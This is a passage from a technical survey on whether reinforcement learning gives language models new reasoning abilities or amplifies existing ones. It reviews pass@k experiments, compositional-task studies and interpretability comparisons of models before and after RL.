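Losses outnumbered gains in every case, including the two AceReason-Nemotron models. Some of this turnover is chance, because a model may solve a very hard problem in one set of samples and miss it in the next. The difference between 16 and 23 for Phi-4 could easily be luck, but the imbalance for ProRL is too large for that. ProRL's developers trained it for unusually long to extend its abilities, and it did gain some new problems, mostly outside mathematics. Training also made it much more reliable on a difficult graph-colouring task, where it succeeded on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model, although both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

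Results from 2026 mostly support the view that RL amplifies what the base model can already do. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, that fall would be a single problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary RL slightly lowered pass@256 on average, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others, though a method that orders the training problems did better. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to solve 29 school-level problems for which its most probable answer had been wrong before RL. The base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

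Larger base models also have rare successes that RL can reinforce. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B can solve difficult problems without worked examples, though correct answers may be infrequent. The paper does not compare these models with RL-trained versions. Companies seldom release the base versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers can't make this comparison for the models where it matters most.

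The clearest exception among these newer results comes from *KARL* (2026), which describes a model, built on GLM 4.5 Air, that learned through RL to search for information over many turns. Its best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best in 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out rare successes by the starting model, since a solution with a probability of 0.01 would appear only 15% of the time. But Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that RL might go further when a model can act, see the result and try again, because the environment then supplies information that the model could not have produced alone.

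## The case that reinforcement learning creates new abilities

The comparisons that favour amplification mostly use mathematics and programming problems, and base models are trained on a great deal of both. If a base model already solves a problem once in 100 attempts, RL can make it more reliable, but there is little left to discover. Researchers who think RL creates new abilities therefore look for problems that a base model fails to solve even in many attempts, although it has the separate skills the solution requires.

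Researchers who think reinforcement learning creates new abilities accept that a model learns nothing directly from a problem it never solves. But they argue that a model can learn a general method by earning rewards on easier problems, then apply that method to harder problems on which it has never earned a reward.

### Learning to apply one function after another

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using a task they invented so that pre-training could not have included it. They wrote 25 functions that each change a string of letters in a fixed way, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Another reverses the string. Applying both in turn to "tihess" gives "sehit".

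They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct solutions to single-function problems. They left the definitions out of the prompts, so the model had to memorise what each name did. Then they trained it with RL on problems that applied two functions in turn, with a reward only if the final string was correct. The training problems combined functions from one group, and the test problems combined functions from another. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model in different ways:

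| Training after the model had learned the functions | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

RL on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90%. If the model had been applying functions in sequence, with independent errors, it would have solved about 0.9³, or 73%, of the three-function problems. It solved almost none, so it lacked something other than reliability on single functions. RL on two-function problems supplied what was missing, and training on a mixture of one-function and two-function problems worked about as well. Accuracy on four-function problems rose from 1% to about 15%, although neither model had been trained on problems with more than two functions.

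The result also holds with many attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead over its starting model shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found on standard tests. But on problems with five functions, the lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because the answer is an exact string, which is harder to guess than a whole number below 1,000.

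Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found no new abilities because they trained and tested models on problems the base models could already solve. Their base model could solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so RL had correct answers to reinforce. The model failed to solve most of the longer problems even with about 1,000 attempts, and RL never directly rewarded solutions to those.

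The first stage of training used only single-function problems, so it may have taught the model to apply one function and stop, making the starting model look less capable than it was. More than half of the starting model's answers to three-function problems ignored the other functions. After RL on two-function problems, the model never made this mistake, and its most common failure was an error in a single function. RL may have removed this tendency as well as teaching a skill. But fine-tuning on correct two-function answers should also have removed it, and that raised accuracy on two-function problems to only 15%.

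### Combining skills in other tasks

Yuan and colleagues tested whether skill at tracing nested string functions carried over to the number puzzle Countdown. They taught a model the basics of both tasks by fine-tuning, then applied RL to the string task alone. The model solved 17% of three-number Countdown puzzles before RL, about 20% after RL on single functions, and 35% after RL that included pairs of functions. A model that had practised combining string functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

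The type of training problem matters in mathematics too. *OMEGA* (2025) tests mathematical skills both separately and in combination. RL often raised accuracy on single skills above 69%, but models that had mastered two skills separately still usually failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the RL problems never required combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but training on single skills may not be enough for the combinations.

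*Composition-RL* (2026) applies this idea to existing problems by chaining them, so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. After RL on chains of two, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after RL on the unchained problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. Because these are averages over eight attempts, they show that the models became more reliable on longer chains, but not that the starting models could never solve them.

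Longer chains also require longer answers, so a model might improve just by learning to keep writing. Park, Kaur and Arora tested this explanation in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) by sorting Countdown solutions by structure. An expression such as (a + b) × (c − d) splits the work evenly, while a + (b × (c − d)) nests each calculation inside the next. During RL, models learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, unbalanced ones. They stayed weaker on expressions that nest to the right than on others of the same depth. If the models had only been learning to write longer answers, structure should have mattered much less. The models also solved puzzles with structures they had not seen in training.

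Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found a similar pattern with facts. They invented biographies and asked questions such as "What is the job of the business partner of this company's chief editor?" The model had to combine two skills, recalling one fact from training and reading the other in the prompt. Fine-tuning directly on such questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar types of question, but 18% on those involving relationships absent from the training questions. A model that first learned the two skills separately, and was then trained with RL to combine them, did better on the unfamiliar relationships, whatever the amount of data. RL produced this improvement only if the model had learned both skills beforehand.

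In all these experiments except *OMEGA*, the researchers either taught the model the separate skills themselves or started from a model that already had them. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* also controls the pre-training. Its model learned from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols using simple rules, and then received a reward only for correct final results. After RL, it solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct answers helped only early in training.

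### Longer training and less familiar problems

Experiments on invented tasks do not show whether ordinary RL runs on ordinary models have the same effect. The best-known evidence that they can comes from the 2025 paper *ProRL*, which continued RL for much longer than usual. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) summarises *ProRL* as finding that the trained model reached strategies that the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling, particularly on tasks where the base model performed poorly.

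Wu and colleagues' tests of a ProRL model only partly support this. The model solved some problems that the starting model could not, mostly outside mathematics, but failed on a larger number that the starting model could solve. It became much more reliable at graph colouring, but the starting model could already solve those problems given enough attempts.

To see whether the type of problem makes a difference, Cheng and colleagues used RL to train the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5 on 92,000 problems from six fields. They compared the models' performance on competition mathematics and Zebra Puzzles before and after training. In a Zebra Puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out who or what belongs in each position.

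| Test | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | The base model catches up at 64 attempts | The RL-trained model stays ahead throughout |
| Zebra Puzzle, logic | RL widens coverage, but the gain levels off at about 32 attempts | RL widens coverage, and success keeps rising with more attempts |

They argue that pre-training covers mathematics much more thoroughly than these puzzles, so models have more to learn from RL on the puzzles. A separate experiment with 3,000 training problems from each field supports this. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved even when a model practised on other fields, which suggests that RL was drawing out existing abilities. Scores on logic, on predicting what a program does and on reading tables hardly improved without practice on those tasks.

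The puzzle result may partly reflect answer format. Three other 7-billion-parameter models, trained with RL mainly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less on Zebra Puzzles. Because the scoring gives partial credit, a random answer in the right format would probably score higher, so these models may often have failed to give a valid answer. If the base model had the same problem, some of the gain from RL came from learning to present a solution.

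In the mathematics result, the number of attempts a base model needs to catch up with the RL-trained model also depends partly on the sampling settings. Allowing less probable tokens restored some of the variety that RL had removed and improved pass@k at large k. Cheng and colleagues advise against treating pass@k as a complete measure of what a model can do.

### Varying what pre-training covers

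Nobody outside Qwen's developers knows how many logic puzzles its pre-training data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pre-training their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems. Each problem describes quantities such as the numbers of animals in several zoos, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it.

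Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the pre-trained model solved nearly all of these, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. An attempt counted as correct only if every intermediate step and the answer were right, so flawed reasoning could not inflate the scores.

Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of this model with RL on 200,000 problems from different ranges:

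| Operations in the RL problems | Effect of RL |
|---|---|
| 7–10 | Rewards soon levelled off, with better first attempts on familiar problems but no gain in pass@128 on them |
| 9–12 | Rewards rose substantially |
| 11–14 | Pass@128 rose on problems with 11–14 and with 15–20 operations |
| 17–20 | Rewards stayed flat, and the model learned little |

On problems within the pre-training range, no version of RL improved pass@128, which matches what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. After RL on problems just beyond that range, the model could solve problems longer than any it had practised, as Yuan and colleagues had found with strings. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Zhang and colleagues call the range just beyond pre-training the model's "edge of competence", and conclude that the two sides had been studying problems of different difficulty. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement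 Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* now presents this as the consensus.

A second experiment varied how much of the pre-training data used a rare setting, such as schools instead of zoos. The pre-training problems had up to 20 operations in the familiar setting but only two in the rare one. The researchers then gave every model the same RL, split evenly between the two settings. When the rare setting had made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, RL failed to teach the model to solve longer problems in that setting. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

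For problems with up to 10 operations, the model mostly reused solution structures it had seen in the familiar setting. For longer problems, it produced more structures of its own. RL can apparently build on very simple examples, but it needs some. Even 1% of the pre-training data could be as much as 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice for such a small model.

These experiments explain the conflict between earlier studies better than either side's original account, but they don't show how common such gains are in practice. The problems require only arithmetic, and the researchers could count the operations in each one. Finding a real model's edge of competence requires sampling many answers to each problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend doing this, keeping the problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves within k attempts, and repeating the selection as the model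 improves.

### Predicting what a base model can learn

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tries to predict the effect of RL from two measurements taken beforehand. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, and primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each step when told which step to take. If both are high, RL should amplify existing solutions. If the model can perform every step but rarely completes a solution, it needs to learn how to combine the steps. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs more supervised training first.

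To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the leading digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The second adds three to the leading digit, so 23451 becomes 53451. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, applied the same RL to each version, and measured success within 64 attempts on 150 new problems:

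| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B, before and after RL | Gemma-3-1B, before and after RL | Qwen2.5-1.5B, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving digits only | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0%, 0% | 0%, 50% | 0%, 0% |
| Both operations, plus 100 combinations | 18%, 48% | 63%, 99% | 7%, 32% |
| Both operations, plus 300 combinations | 89%, 100% | 99%, 100% | 53%, 97% |
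| Moving digits, plus 300 combinations | 3%, 38% | 2%, 24% | 9%, 55% |

Although the two Qwen models performed both operations perfectly, they never combined them correctly and learned nothing from RL. Given a hundred examples of combinations, they produced some correct answers, and RL then made correct answers much more common.

Gemma, an apparent exception, went from 0% to 50% without seeing any combinations, but a few successes before RL seem to have been enough to start the learning. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts. The test on 150 other problems had missed these successes.

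The measure of complete solutions therefore predicted the results fairly well, as long as it covered the problems used in training. The measure of separate steps did worse. The Qwen models that scored perfectly on it learned nothing from RL. All three models in the last row of the table improved considerably with RL, even though they had failed almost every test of adding to a digit on its own. They had learned that operation only as part of a sequence. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring the steps improves the prediction. With three small models and one simple task, they also can't show where the boundaries between the categories lie for real problems.

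The results qualify Yuan and colleagues' conclusion, because their model could already combine two functions occasionally when RL began. Without those occasional successes, knowing the individual functions would probably not have helped. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes one way to help a model with problems it can't solve. A stronger teacher gives guidance on a small number of problems at the limit of the model's ability, so that some attempts succeed and RL can reinforce them. Part of the new ability then comes from the teacher.

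### When a new combination counts as a new ability

Researchers' experimental results now conflict much less than their conclusions, and much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a "new" ability.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a strict definition of a new capability. A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it could eventually solve given unlimited attempts, each with a fixed number of rounds of interaction with its environment. RL creates a new capability only if it adds a problem to this set. Making the model more likely to solve a problem already in the set counts only as an improvement in efficiency.

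The distinction is clear in theory but almost impossible to apply, because unlimited attempts would produce any answer unless the sampling procedure excludes unlikely tokens. By this standard, almost no training could create an ability. Yuan and colleagues make the same point, and settle on about 1,000 attempts as a practical limit.

With any practical limit on the number of attempts, however, amplifying individual steps can produce solutions that the base model would never have found. Suppose a solution requires 50 correct choices in a row and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will succeed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If RL raises the probability of each correct choice to 0.95, the model will succeed about 8% of the time. Whether this counts as amplification or a new ability depends on whether one looks at the individual choices, which the base model already made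 regularly, or at the whole solution, which it would not have produced in any feasible number of attempts.

Yuan and colleagues count this kind of change as a new skill, which they define as a strategy that combines existing abilities to solve previously unsolvable problems. They point out that cognitive scientists describe human learning in the same way. For example, people who can add and multiply still have to learn long multiplication.

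Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, describe similar results in the opposite way. They taught a small Qwen model to solve two kinds of arithmetic puzzle, one where it applies a series of operations to a number and one where it finds the number that the series started from. The model learned to work forwards from the start, backwards from the end, or both. They then trained it with RL on longer puzzles.

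Models that knew only one method levelled off at 50 to 60% accuracy. A model that knew both reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned to work forwards on the first kind of puzzle and backwards on the second. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL selects and improves existing strategies, and report no new ones. They count learning to combine steps as improvement. But the fine-tuning examples paired methods with puzzles at random, so the model's knowledge of which method suits which puzzle was new and can only have come from RL.

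The evidence shows more consistently that RL fails to teach abilities that need something the base model lacks altogether. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models trained to write programs that simulate moving objects could combine skills in ways they almost never managed before RL. But their success rate stayed near zero on qualitatively different kinds of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths, which required a new idea. *OMEGA* reports the same failure in mathematics. RL also could not make up for a setting missing from pre-training in the arithmetic experiments, or teach an operation the model had never seen in Qu's experiments.

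RL can therefore teach a model combinations that it would not have produced in any realistic number of attempts, if the model already has the parts and sometimes succeeds on simpler combinations. None of these experiments shows RL teaching a model a missing part, but most used small models and short training runs. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale RL could also teach the parts.

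### What new theorems show about RL

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for many years. No model can have copied a complete proof from its pre-training data, because none existed. These results show that a system as a whole can combine ideas in ways that nobody had written down.

These results don't show how much of that ability comes from RL. Pre-training supplied the mathematics, and the systems may also have relied on worked examples, software tools and very large numbers of attempts. When a program can check proofs, one correct proof in a million attempts is enough, so a base model's rare successes would count too. To measure what RL contributed, a developer would have to test the model from just before RL with the same tools and number of attempts. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a system that proved one of these theorems.

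The closest available evidence comes from a model of similar size that has not proved open theorems. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, without first showing it examples of written reasoning. Using Yue and colleagues' method, the paper measured the model's rate of success within 1,024 attempts early in training. This rate rose and then levelled off, while the success rate on the first attempt kept improving.

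Tang and colleagues interpret this as a short period of discovery followed by a long period of sharpening. If they are right, each side of the dispute has described part of the same process, and whether reinforcement learning appears to create new abilities depends partly on when researchers measure them. But the early rise may include problems the base model could already have solved if a better prompt had led it to reason at length. The base model seldom wrote out its reasoning step by step, and the reward depended partly on putting the answer in a required format.

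Scale also helped. After 3,600 training steps, the trillion-parameter model solved 89% of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt, while a related model with 104 billion parameters solved 72% after 5,200 steps. Larger models may discover more during RL, or they may start with more for RL to bring out. Tang and colleagues favour the second explanation. They call what a model learned in pre-training a "rigid upper bound" and argue that RL cannot supply a mathematical concept or proof technique that the pre-training data lacked.

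## What reinforcement learning changes inside the model

Test scores can't show how RL improves a model, because the same gain could come from using existing mechanisms more reliably or from building new ones. Researchers have therefore compared models' activations, weights and attention heads before and after RL. Most have found small changes, but these are weaker evidence than they seem that RL amplifies existing mechanisms.

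### Following the same features through training

Two sparse autoencoders trained separately will divide the same activation into different features. A feature found before RL may then have no exact counterpart afterwards. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* avoids this by training one autoencoder on activations pooled from 13 checkpoints of the same model, covering the first 600 steps of RL. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so instruction tuning had already taken place. The researchers then froze the autoencoder's 12,288 features and measured each one at every checkpoint:

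drift = average activation after RL − average activation before RL

Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were near the output. The researchers interpreted each feature by looking at the tokens on which it was most active. RL had strengthened features for arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. The researchers call these features scaffolding. RL had weakened features for the things and units mentioned in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

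The reward required a correct answer inside a particular marker, so the researchers scored correctness and presentation separately. They also steered the starting model by adding the directions of the strengthened features to its residual stream:

| Model | Correct and marked as required | Correct, however presented | Marked as required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
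| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The paper's abstract says steering recovers about 80% of RL's gain, although in these figures steering does slightly better than RL. Either way, most of the gain came from how the model presented its answers. On one problem, the model reached the correct answer, 7, both before and after RL, but marked it in the required way only after RL. The rise in correct answers from 27.5% to 30.8% is within sampling error.

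### Reasoning features and longer training

The researchers also identified a small set of features for arithmetic reasoning. Deleting them from the RL-trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%. Deleting a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. The trained model's accuracy therefore depends on the reasoning features, not just the formatting features.

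Yet adding the reasoning features to the starting model raised accuracy by only about 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from RL, even in the best version, which held the features at a fixed level. These features stayed active as the RL-trained model wrote, but faded in the starting model. The researchers suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain, which holding the features at a fixed level can't reproduce. But the result is also consistent with RL having changed how other parts of the network use the features, or having built something the autoencoder missed.

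The study's strongest evidence for amplification is that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could already solve all 29 GSM8K problems that RL fixed, given 64 attempts at each. It needed far fewer for most of them:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

A group of eight answers would usually contain a correct one for RL to reinforce, so we can't infer from the result what happens on problems the base model almost never solves.

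How much of RL's gain prompting can match also seems to depend on how hard the problems are. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly all of the gain from RL, which reached 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from RL, which reached 61.4%.

Longer training improved the model's answers as well as their presentation. Progress had seemed to level off because the learning rate was shrinking. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the model gave correct answers 40.8% of the time, regardless of how they were presented, compared with 30.0% before RL. The researchers call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They don't report whether the starting model could have solved the additional problems if given many attempts, so the gain may be in reliability.

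### Can the model recognise errors any better?

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested whether training changes how a model represents mistakes. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained probes on 13 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to distinguish the altered solutions from the originals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training for one type of error, and their scores for two other types were similarly stable.

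Other probes distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 when applied at the final answer, but did little better than chance when applied at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RL changed the model's output but not its underlying reasoning.

However, their first checkpoint came after 200 steps of RL. If this model changed as quickly as the one in the fixed-feature study, most of the change had already happened by then. Recognising a planted error is also only one part of solving a problem, and a model could learn to choose better steps without getting better at representing bad ones.

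### Steering a base model to reason

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tries to rebuild the effect of RL by combining the ability to carry out a reasoning step, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach, with the knowledge of when to take that step.

Researchers used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds. They then ran the reasoning model's solutions through its base model and found the tokens at which the two models would continue differently. For each kind of sentence, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's residual stream, made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token. A small network set the strength of the vector.

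In the test, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside it. As long as both predict the same next token, the base model continues unaided. When they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add. The measure of success is

gap closed = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

On average, steering closed about 76% of the gap for four models trained with RL directly from a base model, and 11% for four distilled models. These are some of the results on MATH-500:

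| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ 32B | Fine-tuning, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

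For the RL-trained models, this required steering only about 5 to 12% of tokens. The choice of vector mattered. In two of these models, the full method closed about 77% of the gap across two tests, while choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20 to 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the base model worse.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches new ones. Timing may explain why steering worked here, whereas holding the arithmetic features at a fixed level did not. But the reasoning model supplies that timing at every token, and deciding when to change approach may be the hardest part of solving a problem. If RL taught the model to do this, then RL may have taught it a new skill in Yuan and colleagues' sense of a strategy for combining existing abilities.

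On MATH-500, steering also left 40 to 50% of the gap open for the two larger RL-trained models, which the average obscures. The remaining gap could come from new reasoning steps or from the crudeness of steering with at most 15 vectors. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about the low scores for distilled models.

### Why changing few weights can matter

RL also appears to leave most of a model's parameters unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after RL and found that 68.5 to 96.0% of parameters had not changed, compared with only 6 to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The parameters that RL changed were spread across nearly all layers. When the researchers repeated two training runs but let only those parameters change, they got nearly identical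 models.

Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and the models stored their parameters in a 16-bit format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format rounds away any update smaller than about 1/256 of the parameter's size. RL typically uses such small learning rates that most updates fall below this limit. The paper cites earlier work in which training at full precision eliminated the sparsity. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding makes the pattern more visible but doesn't explain why the larger updates favour some parameters over others.

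Sparse updates also occur outside RL. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, about 91% of its parameters stayed the same, whereas preference training on unfamiliar text left only 7 to 8% unchanged. They conclude that sparsity depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles what the model already writes. This fits the view that RL searches near existing behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a long series of small changes adding up to a large one.

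Even 5% of a seven-billion-parameter model is 350 million parameters, and small changes to them can add up. Suppose a unit sums 4,096 weighted inputs, each equal to 1, and training changes every weight by 0.0001. The unit's output moves by 0.41 if all the changes have the same sign, but typically by only about 0.006 if the signs are random. The size of the individual changes therefore does not determine how much the model's behaviour will change.

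The number of directions in which the weights change can also be misleading. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates changed each weight matrix in almost every independent direction. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes research that traces most of RL's reasoning gain to a single dominant direction in each matrix. Both findings can be true if changes in most directions have little effect on reasoning.

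### Comparing circuits before and after RL

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) searched for the circuit of attention heads that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct uses to answer science questions in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They repeated the search after supervised fine-tuning and again after further training with RL. The original circuit had 297 heads. The fine-tuned model's circuit included about 52% of them, and the RL-trained model's about 68%.

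Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because the original circuit contains more than half of the model's heads. A random set of heads as large as the RL-trained model's circuit would include about 51% of the original circuit's heads, and one as large as the fine-tuned model's circuit would include about 46%. The RL-trained model's overlap is well above chance, but about a third of the heads in its circuit were not in the original one. Those heads existed before training, so RL may have reused them, but it did not simply make the old circuit run more reliably.

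The RL-trained model preserved more of the circuit even though its output probabilities had moved further from the original model's. In this model at least, the change in output probabilities was a poor guide to internal change. The comparison covers only attention heads. It also doesn't isolate the effect RL would have had on the original model, because RL started from the fine-tuned model.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a comparison of circuits for mathematics, supports the same conclusion. It found that RL added some attention heads, spread across the layers, to a small Qwen model's circuits, but far fewer than fine-tuning or distillation did.

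### What feature comparisons can miss

To look for features that RL creates, researchers often use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. With two models, a simple measure of ownership is

RL model's share = length of its vector / (length of its vector + length of the base model's vector)

A share near 0.5 means both models have the feature, and a share near 1 means only the RL-trained model does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that most features had shares near 0.5 and that features strongly specific to one model were rare.

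*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared three models and found no feature that belonged mainly to an RL-trained model. But that model used some shared features differently from the model it started from. A feature for "Wait" was active 34% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 52% more often. An ordinary crosscoder can't measure this difference because it calculates a single activation of each feature for all the models together, so Yu and colleagues had to enter one model's activations in every model's place to measure how that model used each feature.

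The design of the crosscoder can also determine whether RL-specific features appear. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) reserved some features for a model that RL had trained to call software tools. Many of these features responded to the format of tool calls, and boosting one of them made the trained model choose the right tool much more often. But the reserved features belonged to the RL-trained model by construction, and a crosscoder without reserved features produced no such group. Shportko and colleagues don't claim that RL gave the model an ability it entirely lacked.

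Crosscoders can also make the opposite error. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that one common design regularly attributes features that both models share to the fine-tuned model alone.

New features are easiest to miss if they are rare. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. In the more realistic version, the best design recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all among the most frequent. An autoencoder trained only on a base model may also miss new features because its training data included nothing that RL adds. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that autoencoders trained on a base model worked nearly as well on an instruction-tuned model as those trained on the tuned model itself, judged by next-token prediction. Tuning may still have added features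 that have little effect on this measure.

The fixed-feature study avoids the simplest form of this problem because 12 of its 13 checkpoints came from after RL had begun. But its autoencoder left 52% of the variation in activations unexplained before RL and 54% afterwards. The small increase suggests that RL added little that the dictionary doesn't cover, though the dictionary could easily have missed a few rare features. The researchers designed an artificial test of whether their method would detect a new feature, but the paper reports no results from it.

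The choice of tasks is a more basic limitation. These internal comparisons mostly cover mathematics, science questions and tool calls, where the starting models already had much of the ability they needed. The clearest behavioural evidence that reinforcement learning creates new abilities comes from invented tasks, such as applying several string functions in turn, but none of the internal comparisons examined a model that had learned such a task.

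## Whether latent plans give reinforcement learning something to build on

The findings on planning and on RL seem to fit together into a simple argument:

1. Pre-trained models hold latent plans.
2. RL strengthens what a model can already do.
3. So when RL makes a model better at problems that need planning, it mainly draws out planning that pre-training supplied.

The conclusion may be true, but the evidence for the first two steps doesn't establish it.

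### What the argument needs

The first step requires base models to plan in the kinds of tasks that RL trains. The clearest example of a rhyme plan comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a post-trained model, and most open models seem to choose their rhymes late. Base models prepare for a noun that comes just after its article. Even a well-formed rhyme plan only has to hold one word for about eight tokens, while a solution to a competition problem may depend on a method that the model has to choose at the start and follow for hundreds of tokens, or abandon if it fails. The Qwen-3 results on "an" and on couplets also showed that skill at one kind of planning is poor evidence of skill at another.

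The studies behind the second step measured finished answers, so they show that RL makes successful answers more frequent, but not whether it acts on any plans behind them. RL can reinforce a latent plan only if some sampled answers follow it and earn more reward than the others. Yet a model computes the same activations for the same prompt, so all eight answers in a GRPO group start from the same internal state and differ only because different tokens are sampled. RL therefore compares eight texts but cannot compare different starting plans. Its update can still change the shared starting state, because gradients from later tokens reach it.

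Even if both steps were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Pre-training also teaches arithmetic, and RL might improve arithmetic without changing planning. RL might also teach planning that doesn't depend on anything learned in pre-training.

### Choosing subgoals instead of tokens

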